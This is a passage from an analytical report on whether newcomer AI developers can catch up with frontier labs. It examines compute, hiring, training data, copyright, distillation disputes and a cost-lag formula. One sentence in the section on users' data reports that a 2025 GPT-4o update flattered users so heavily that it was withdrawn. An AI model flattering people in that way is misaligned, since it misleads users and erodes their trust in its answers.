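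Magic reports an even bigger gain with far less money. It says it matched V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the computing power, for roughly $0.5 million, and then beat every open base model with a $4 million run. These results measure only how well the models predict text. If the results hold up, a company does not need Microsoft's resources to find better pre-training methods, though it would still need many more chips to use them at Microsoft's scale.

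A base model is not yet a product, and MAI-Base-2 was still in post-training when Microsoft announced it. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that developers compare base models by their log-perplexity, an idea set out by Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. For every token in a test text, one takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The score is then

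log-perplexity = average of −ln(*p*),

so a lower score is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models are below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce breakthroughs in mathematics. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft published a score of 0.819 for MAI-Base-2, as the Chinese news outlet behind 界面新闻's *微软AI首席执行官苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026) reported. In terms of the probability given to the right token, these scores correspond to about 40 per cent for GPT-4, 44 per cent for MAI-Base-2 and 47 per cent for the model that did well in mathematics.

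The differences in score look small, but a good score does not guarantee a good product. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning, so a company with a base model as good as GPT-5.2's could in principle still have a product no better than GPT-4. Scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Microsoft used OpenAI's method for MAI-Base-1, and if it did so again, this comparison is fairer than most.

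Microsoft had an advantage that ordinary newcomers lack, because a 2025 agreement gives it rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 and, for a shorter time, to OpenAI's confidential research methods. According to *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (凤凰网科技, 2026), which cites Business Insider, Suleyman said that the tests against OpenAI's models were private and drew on technical information that Microsoft holds about them. Microsoft says it did not distil other companies' models into MAI-Thinking-1, but a team that knows which designs worked for OpenAI can skip many experiments and may also be able to use a smaller final training run.

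The comparison was also with an older model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI released it on 26 June (Deutscher, *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*, 2026) and must have finished its base model some time before that. Microsoft's announcement came 16 weeks after the release, when its own model still needed post-training. By October, OpenAI had also replaced GPT-5.6 as its best model with GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026).

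### Amazon sells its own models and Claude

Amazon announced its Titan language models in 2023 and the stronger Nova family in December 2024. In Amazon's own comparison, the best Nova model then available trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in general knowledge, science and coding. Amazon also hired the founders of Adept, a start-up that made AI agents, and Covariant, a start-up that made software for robots, in 2024. Pieter Abbeel, one of Covariant's founders, took charge of Amazon's research on frontier models in December 2025.

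A year later, that group released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and office work. In tests that Amazon (2026) drew from its own businesses, Ergo beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but scored well below Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Amazon was thus about one generation behind, more than three and a half years after Titan.

Amazon can't have been short of chips, though its largest data centre serves Anthropic. Its voice assistant Alexa+ has used Claude alongside Amazon's own Nova models since 2025, and the company also profits when its cloud customers choose Claude. It therefore has less reason than most developers to give its own researchers the best machines. Microsoft is in a similar position because it received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026.

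### Meta before and after its hiring drive

Meta had both chips and experienced researchers. It opened its AI laboratory in 2013, and its Llama models were for a time the most popular open-weight models. In October 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said the company was training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s.

Llama 4 disappointed people when it came out in April 2025. Meta had entered a special version of one of the models, Maverick, in a popular leaderboard, where it came second, but the downloadable version came 32nd. Meta delayed the largest model, Behemoth, and never released it. Maverick took about 2.4 million GPU-hours to train, compared with about 2.8 million for DeepSeek's V3, so it was hardly a test of what 100,000 chips can do. But Meta also used Behemoth to train Maverick, and Behemoth took many times more computing power.

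Meta then spent heavily on people. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. It hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, some on the enormous pay packages described above. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. In independent tests, the model scored a few points below the best models of the time.

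Meta said it could now match Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute. Methods across the industry are estimated to become three times as efficient each year, so about a threefold improvement would have been normal in the twelve months between the two models. The remaining factor of at least three came from Meta catching up after a poor start. This is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of hiring, since Meta had many chips both times, but in between it also bought more chips and rebuilt its training software and data.

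Despite its hiring, Meta was still not among the leaders in December 2026. In Amazon's tests, Meta's open-weight model Muse Spark Open trailed Ergo on most tasks, often by a wide margin, though it may be weaker than Meta's best model.

### xAI reached the frontier and fell back

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven others, many of whom had worked at Google DeepMind, Google or OpenAI. Its Colossus supercomputer gave it plenty of chips. Outside estimates put the training compute of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 150 times that of DeepSeek-V3.

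Grok 4 ranked first on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, for a month, until OpenAI released GPT-5. So a company with enough money, chips and experienced founders could go from nothing to the frontier in 28 months. Of the cases here, this one best supports the view that money can buy parity.

xAI did not stay there. At least half of the twelve founders had left by February 2026, when SpaceX took over the company. On 10 November 2026 Musk said that Grok 4.8, which was not yet out, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. He expected Grok 5 to pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Musk had earlier expected Grok 5 itself by the end of 2025, so the forecast deserves some caution.

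Even given the price Anthropic pays, SpaceX's decision to rent it so many machines suggests that Grok lacked something other than computing power.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot came close with less

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the American export controls. DeepSeek hired mainly young researchers, and more than half of them had never studied or worked outside China. It trained V3 in under two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At $2 per GPU-hour, the training cost $5.6 million.

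The company said that figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for the full cost of building DeepSeek. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent around $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek had far fewer resources than Meta but more than an ordinary start-up.

Moonshot was also founded in 2023. Its main founder, Yang Zhilin, had done research at Google and Meta during his doctorate in the United States. Alibaba led a funding round of more than $1 billion in early 2024 and reportedly paid partly in cloud credits. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3. In December 2026, its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on most of the public benchmarks reported by Amazon, one of the largest owners of AI chips in the world.

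DeepSeek and Moonshot may have come close to the leading models partly by learning from them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused both companies of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers for distillation. Neither has shown that it could have come as close without more advanced models to learn from.

The table compares the models' training compute. The estimates for the first four models use the same formula as Mertens and colleagues but count only active parameters.

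| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | How good it was |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About level with GPT-4o, then seven months old |
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁴, plus its share of Behemoth's | 32nd on a popular leaderboard |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Among the best open-weight models |
| MAI-Thinking-1, June 2026 | 7.0 × 10²⁴, before reinforcement learning | Close to Sonnet 4.6 in Microsoft's tests |
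| Grok 4, July 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶, including reinforcement learning | First for about a month |
| MAI-Base-2, October 2026 | About 4 to 5 × 10²⁵ | Unfinished; by Suleyman's account, ahead of GPT-5.6's base model |

### Parity, a near-match or neither?

Six companies are too few for statistical analysis, and they differ in much more than computing power. Amazon and Microsoft profit from other developers' models, xAI had to build everything from scratch, and DeepSeek had to work around export controls.

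The two groups are also not equally representative. Few companies have ever had as many chips as Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI, so those four account for most of the attempts made with that much computing power. DeepSeek and Moonshot are two successes out of many attempts. If 40 of the developers in the OECD's count each had a one-in-twenty chance of coming close, about two would do so, and those two would get most of the attention. Few people outside China noticed when 01.AI, a well-funded start-up founded in the same year as DeepSeek, gave up training very large models in early 2025. Comparing the rich companies with DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore makes computing power look less useful than it is.

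Rich companies can also hide failures by not releasing weak models. Outsiders know about Behemoth only because Meta announced it too early.

Even so, a delayed near-match has been more common than either of the other two outcomes. Each of the four companies has come within about a generation of the leaders, usually after two or three years of hiring and at least one disappointing model. Only xAI reached parity, and only briefly. A newcomer with similar resources could reasonably expect to build a useful model some months behind the leaders, but not to take the lead. Such a model is good enough to replace an expensive supplier in many products, as Microsoft has done.

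The last step may be so hard because rich companies lack the know-how to keep producing leading models, or because they have not given their own teams enough of their chips. Microsoft seems to favour the second explanation. In *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the transcript of its June keynote, Microsoft AI says that "Intelligence is now a function of compute." By Suleyman's account, MAI-Base-2 had only a quarter of the computing power OpenAI used, so Microsoft could test this explanation by giving its developers as much as OpenAI's have. xAI's history is a reason to doubt that this would be enough. The company put more computing power into Grok 4 than almost anyone had put into a model before, but it was behind again a month later.

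## Whether training data is a barrier

The companies that were rich in computing power were also rich in data. Meta has its users' posts, Microsoft owns GitHub and LinkedIn, and xAI belongs to the same company as X. None of them has stayed at the frontier, so a large private collection of data is evidently not enough. A newcomer might still lack data that it needs, and that depends on the kind:

| Kind of data | Can a newcomer get it? | Price | Who holds it exclusively |
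|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Yes, though more sites now block crawlers | Free to download, but filtering costs staff time and computing power | Almost nobody |
| Licensed archives | Usually | About $20 million to $60 million a year for a large publisher or forum | Platforms that keep data for their own models, such as Google with much of YouTube |
| Expert examples and practice environments | Yes | About $85 an hour for an expert, and hundreds or thousands of dollars for a practice task | Each developer keeps what it commissions |
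| Records of a product's users | Only by attracting users | Rarely for sale | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other owners of popular products |
| Outputs of other models | Yes, but the leaders forbid using theirs to build a rival | From cents to tens of dollars per million tokens | Developers with unreleased models |

### Open data and data for sale

Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, argued in April 2026 that newcomers can download or buy the data they need. Both work at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Common Crawl, a free archive, contains 50 billion web pages, and brokers and publishers sell more data. Google and Meta had far more user data than OpenAI when ChatGPT came out, but in December 2025 ChatGPT still had 61 per cent of the chatbot market and Google's Gemini had 15 per cent. Abbott and Marar add that having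 the right data matters more than having a lot of it. A face-recognition system learns more from 100,000 varied faces than from a million faces of one race.

Part of the disagreement is about the definition of "barrier". Abbott and Marar count an entry cost as a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than regulation would. Under that definition, a start-up that cannot afford enough data might face no barrier, and they could be right about competition law even if data keep some newcomers out.

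Their evidence is strongest for web text. FineWeb, a free dataset from 2024, has 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3. But they overstate the case when they write that GPT-3 and Grok learned entirely from public data. OpenAI never explained where two of GPT-3's book collections came from, and the page they cite for Grok also mentions the social network X.

Free data are also getting harder to collect. Marty and Warin point out that Reddit, Stack Exchange and Twitter (now X) have restricted access or started charging for it. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Developers that crawled those sites earlier still have their copies.

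Training data licences are expensive for a start-up but cheap compared with computing power. Press reports put Google's deal with Reddit at $60 million a year, Amazon's with The New York Times at $20 million to $25 million a year, and OpenAI's with News Corp at more than $250 million over five years. At Amodei's prices, $60 million would rent about 5 megawatts of computing capacity for a year.

The OECD worries that such deals could become exclusive and shut newcomers out. An archive's owner usually has good reason to sell to several developers. If five developers would each pay $60 million a year, one that wanted exclusive access would have to offer more than $300 million. Reddit sold access to OpenAI three months after its deal with Google became public.

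### What copyright adds to the bill

In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Alsup also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, but not to build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Anthropic spent the same amount on computing in an average month in the first half of 2026. The settlement would cover more than six years of MiniMax's computing at its 2025 rate of spending.

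The $3,000 is the price of pirating a book, not of training on it. If a second-hand book costs $20 to buy and scan, the same 480,000 books would cost less than $10 million. A newcomer that follows Alsup's ruling can therefore get books quite cheaply, though scanning them takes time.

Other courts might be less generous. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another San Francisco judge, Vince Chhabria, decided a similar case in Meta's favour because the authors suing it had brought too little evidence. But Chhabria thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, since the model's output could ruin the market for them. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics. The same month, a London court ruled that an image model was not itself an illegal copy of Getty's photographs.

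The cost of a lawsuit can also force a newcomer to close before a court rules, while OpenAI and Anthropic can afford years of litigation. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, used legal summaries from Thomson Reuters to train a rival search tool. It closed in early 2021 and blamed the cost of the case. A judge rejected its fair-use defence four years later.

### Experts and practice environments

Post-training requires material that hardly exists on the web, such as an experienced tax lawyer's reasoning about a difficult case. Developers hire experts to write it. Mercor, a company that recruits them, said in October 2025 that it was paying more than $1.5 million a day to contractors, who earned over $85 an hour on average.

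Developers also buy practice environments for reinforcement learning. An environment might be a copy of an online shop, with a task such as returning a faulty item and a program that checks whether the model did it. The task has to be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing about which approach works better. Developers therefore have to keep buying harder tasks as their models improve.

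The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. It also reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion on data in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030. A newcomer could start by spending less, since 100,000 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $100 million. But the newcomer would also need researchers who could tell which tasks its model was ready for.

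Meta's purchase of 49 per cent of Scale AI gave it influence over a company that also supplied data to Google and OpenAI. Both customers moved work elsewhere, and Scale's competitors, such as Mercor, grew quickly. Losing a supplier did not stop Google or OpenAI from training leading models, though a small developer might have found the change harder.

China's market for expert data is less developed. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests that Chinese developers may use American models' answers to make up for this. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that Chinese suppliers will fill the gap, because the business has low margins and is easy to enter.

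### Have users' data improved a frontier model?

Users of a popular product supply questions, corrections and complaints, which its developer can use to improve the next model and attract more users. The OECD lists this feedback loop as a risk to competition but does not measure it. Marty and Warin give ChatGPT as their example, but they infer the benefit from its number of users.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, gives some direct evidence. OpenAI collected tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from customers, and hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Users' prompts made the questions realistic, but OpenAI relied on paid workers to judge the answers, and a newcomer could hire such workers too.

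Cursor, which makes programming software, is a clearer example of a company learning from its users. It rewards its autocomplete model when programmers accept a suggestion and penalises it when they do not. In September 2025 it reported that a new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28 per cent more often. Autocomplete is a narrow task in which users respond to each suggestion immediately, so the result may not carry over to a general model.

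Users' approval can also mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI gave more weight to ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it updated GPT-4o. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Anthropic reached the frontier while generally not training on consumers' chats, and with far fewer consumers than ChatGPT. In August 2025 it changed its policy to train on those chats unless consumers opted out, so it presumably expects them to help. Records of AI agents doing long jobs might be worth more than ordinary chats because they show where a model goes wrong, but no developer has published a test of how much such records improve a frontier model.

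### What passes from teacher to student

In distillation, a "teacher" model produces answers and a "student" model trains on them. In the original 2015 version, the student learned to match all the probabilities the teacher gave. If the teacher gave Canberra 97 per cent and Sydney 2 per cent as the capital of Australia, the student would learn both the right answer and the most plausible wrong one. Outsiders normally see only the teacher's text, so Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes today's practice as a form of synthetic data. A teacher can also write practice tasks, clean a dataset or grade the student's work.

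DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 measured how much a student model can gain from a teacher. DeepSeek trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. One was trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts and scored 47 per cent on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The other was trained on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own models and scored 72.6 per cent, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1 itself. The student picked up most of the teacher's ability in mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

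Distillation takes little compute because the leading developer has already done the search for good solutions. Suppose a developer's model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. The developer has to generate about a million tokens to get one good solution. A follower whose teacher model solves the problem on the first attempt needs only 10,000.

The student does not receive the teacher's weights, training software or unpublished methods. It learns little about subjects that nobody asked the teacher about, and it still needs a good base model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that the result depends partly on how many answers the follower obtains and how much computing power it has for training. Reuters, in the article carried by AsiaOne, also reports that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. According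 to the article, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who had trained a Qwen model with about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

### The complaints

American complaints began with DeepSeek. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, traces them to January 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of distilling OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed figures. It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies:

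| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading other models' answers |

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, who writes *Interconnects*, that the exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At Opus 4.5's list price of $25 per million output tokens, even 400 billion tokens would cost only $10 million. But 400 billion is less than 3 per cent of the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2, so distillation on this scale could replace much of the post-training data but hardly any of the pre-training data.

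CNAS argues that even a third of the total would be far more than the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is estimated to have used to fine-tune R1. But the three companies' shares were unequal. DeepSeek had less than 1 per cent of the exchanges, or about 1 billion to 4 billion tokens if its exchanges were of average length. MiniMax had almost four fifths, yet its founder later rated its M4 model only 50 out of 100. The number of answers a company collects is evidently a poor guide to the quality of its models, although Anthropic may not have detected all of the collection.

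Later complaints focused on Moonshot. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

Developers have responded with tighter restrictions. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, checks some kinds of account more strictly and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. Many American developers also hide their models' full reasoning. In April 2026 a House of Representatives committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish unauthorised distillation.

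### The replies

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation against Moonshot in a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It said there was no evidence and that American companies distilled Chinese models too. It also pointed out how soon Chinese models had followed American ones, which is a weak defence because a follower can collect answers very quickly. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

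The ministry's complaint about evidence is stronger. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers outside the company also noted the lack of proof, and that some credited K3's technical innovations. Anthropic was much more specific earlier, when it matched account data to Moonshot's senior staff. But records of who asked Claude questions cannot show how much the answers improved Kimi.

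An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, according to AsiaOne, saying it was only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) accepts that a leading model's answers are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but doubts that losing access to those answers would slow Chinese developers much.

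A proper test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS says this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outsider has. It still thinks the companies would be unlikely to go to so much trouble if distillation didn't help them. That is a reasonable inference, but a company would also do this to save only a few months or a few million dollars.

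Newcomers can also train on the outputs of models whose licences allow it. Thinking Machines pre-trained its own model, Inkling, and then used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin post-training, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If Kimi was trained on Claude's outputs, some of Claude's ability may have reached an American competitor that could not lawfully have trained on Claude directly. Lambert thinks that strong open-weight models remove the need to use Claude or GPT for distillation, as he writes in *How distillation is used today*.

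Interconnected expects that an end to distillation from American models would hurt China's independent developers most, while large companies such as ByteDance could use data from their own products instead. Microsoft says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling other companies' models, which suggests that a rich company can manage without such distillation.

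## Whether falling costs let latecomers catch up

The cost of training a leading model has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, but the cost of matching any particular model falls as chips and methods improve and as better data and distillation save followers work. A latecomer can therefore make better models every year and still fall further behind. How far behind it falls depends on how fast its budget grows, and how much that matters depends on what its customers want the model to do.

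### The cost of a leading model

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95 per cent range of 2.0 to 3.1. For models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, the biggest expenses were accelerators and staff, at tens of millions of dollars each, while energy made up only 2 to 6 per cent of the cost. If costs kept growing at that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

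Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in cost higher, at 3.5-fold a year, and its other estimates fit this fairly well. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the first figure by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year.

Growth in the cost of the most expensive training runs may have slowed since GPT-4. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has risen only about tenfold since that model came out in 2023. That is roughly a doubling each year, whereas growth of 3.5-fold a year would have raised the cost about 65-fold. Developers publish so little about their largest runs that the data may miss some of them. But GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5,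 which fits a slowdown. Epoch AI expected growth to resume because companies had kept building data centres.

Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, so a newcomer that budgeted for the final run alone could need ten times as much. Total computing budgets have also grown fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include the computing used to serve customers, but they suggest that 3.5-fold annual growth is a reasonable estimate for the leaders' whole budgets as well as for their final runs.

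Very few organisations can raise money on this scale. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Thinking Machines' $2 billion would pay for less than three weeks of Anthropic's computing at the third-quarter rate.

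### The cost of matching it

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. Published estimates range from threefold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three near the bottom of that range: a halving every eight months (2.8-fold a year) from Epoch AI, about fourfold from Amodei, and about threefold from a study of open models' prices.

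Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale and scored 179 models on it. To find out how much computing power alone raises a score, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of the same generation shared a training recipe. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. Their central estimate is sixfold a year, but Llama 2 alone implies fourfold and Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. The full range runs from no progress to 50-fold.

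The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published one of the highest estimates. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* expects about 20-fold progress in the coming year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200. Epoch AI thinks changing the statistical assumptions could move some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suspects that much of the progress comes from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, a follower may be able to get part of the progress by buying data from suppliers or distilling a stronger model.

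Cheaper chips add to the saving. If, over a year, better methods halve the computing power a model needs and a dollar comes to buy 1.5 times as much of it, the model's cost falls to a third. A threefold yearly fall in cost is therefore a cautious assumption. Woodward and Rogoyski are more cautious. They write that a developer could replicate a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 for single-digit millions in 2026, a fall of roughly tenfold in three years.

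The price of using models has fallen too. The OECD's index of quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Other measures show faster falls. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Zhang and colleagues used OpenRouter data to estimate a fall of about 70 per cent a year.

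Falling prices help customers but limit what a latecomer can charge. If it matches a leading model a year late, it can charge only about half of what the leader charged, even on the OECD's slower measure of price decline. It may make up for this by selling more tokens. The OECD points out that AI agents use far more tokens per task, so the cost of using AI can rise even as each token gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. As long as that continues, a latecomer with spare machines can sell to customers the leaders don't have the capacity to serve.

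### How long a smaller budget takes to catch up

Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on a model this year and a follower has $100 million. If both budgets grow 3.5-fold, the follower will have $350 million next year. If the cost of matching the leader's model falls by two-thirds over the same period, to $333 million, the follower will be able to afford it about a year after the leader.

To put this more generally, let the leader's spending grow by a factor *g* each year, let the cost of a fixed capability fall by a factor *r*, and let the follower always spend a share *s* of the leader's budget. The follower can afford the leader's old model after *L* years, when *s* × *g*^*L* × *r*^*L* = 1. Solving for the lag gives

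*L* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g* × *r*).

The table uses *g* = 3.5. An *r* of 1.5 reflects cheaper chips but no improvement in methods. An *r* of 9 combines cheaper chips with Ho and colleagues' central estimate of improvement in methods, and an *r* of 30 combines them with MIRI's.

| Yearly fall in cost (*r*) | Lag with half the leader's budget | Lag with a tenth | Lag with a hundredth | Extra lag each year on a fixed dollar budget |
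|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5 months | 17 months | 33 months | 9 months |
| 3-fold | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| 9-fold | 2 months | 8 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| 30-fold | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months | 3 months |

Disagreement about *r* has a limited effect on estimates of how far followers lag. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget, a 20-fold difference in *r* changes the lag only from 17 months to 6. Additional spending also has diminishing returns. With *r* at 3, raising the budget from a hundredth of the leader's to a tenth shortens the lag by a year, and so does raising it from a tenth to the full amount. A company can therefore stay a year behind on a tenth of the leader's budget.

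A follower with a fixed dollar budget is in a much worse position, because its share of the leader's budget shrinks each year. With *r* at 3, its lag grows by ln(*g*)/ln(*g* × *r*), or about half a year, each year, so a follower that starts one year behind will be about two years behind after two years. Its models still improve, but at slightly less than half the leader's pace.

### What the formula leaves out

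The formula treats the whole budget as spending on training runs, but a follower may be able to skip some of the leader's experiments. Suppose the leader spends $10 billion on research computing, including $1 billion on the final run, and the follower has $1 billion in total. If the follower also needs nine tenths of its money for experiments, it has $100 million for its final run, a tenth of what the leader spent, and lags by a year. If it needs only half, it has $500 million for the run and the lag falls to about four months.

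Denain and Wu looked for this saving in the spending of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If followers can learn from leaders, final training runs should make up a larger share of research spending at MiniMax and Z.ai than at OpenAI. The shares give no clear sign of this, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

Other omissions make the formula too optimistic. It assumes that a follower gets every new method as soon as the leader has it, but leaders keep some methods secret. It also assumes that a follower can turn money into computing power immediately and at the leader's prices, but a large site takes years to build, lenders charge newcomers more, and Chinese developers cannot legally import the best American chips.

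The leaders' spending cannot grow 3.5-fold a year indefinitely either. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold, so the largest runs are using a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that making the supply of computing power grow much faster would require dramatic economic changes.

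Slower growth in the leader's budget would help some followers and hurt others. If that budget only doubled each year and *r* stayed at 3, a follower on a fixed budget would fall about five months further behind each year instead of six. But a follower that always spent a tenth as much as the leader would be 15 months behind instead of 12, because its own budget would also grow more slowly.

### Whether better methods favour large developers

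The formula also assumes that a new method saves every developer the same proportion of computing power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

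The researchers began with a small transformer and changed one feature at a time, such as the way the model keeps track of word order or the rule for adjusting its weights. After each change, they measured how much computing power the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements together, including the switch to the transformer from an older architecture called the LSTM, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

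The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The benefit of the other features did not grow with scale. A transformer without the improvements made since 2017 was behind a modern one by about the same factor at every size.

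Extending these trends to the computing power of notable models in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gives the following gains over an LSTM:

| Improvement | Gain in efficiency | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| The other improvements they counted | 2.6-fold | No |
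| All together | About 3,360-fold | |

For someone training with a millionth as much computing power, a decade of better methods may have yielded only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips over ten years. Small developers therefore got far less out of the same published inventions.

This can lengthen a follower's lag. Suppose a new architecture makes the leader's training ten times as efficient but a smaller rival's only six times. A rival with a tenth of the leader's budget would have only 6 per cent of the leader's useful computing power, and with *g* at 3.5 and *r* at 3 its lag would grow from 12 months to 14. The rival may also fail to discover such a method, because it can look mediocre in a small experiment.

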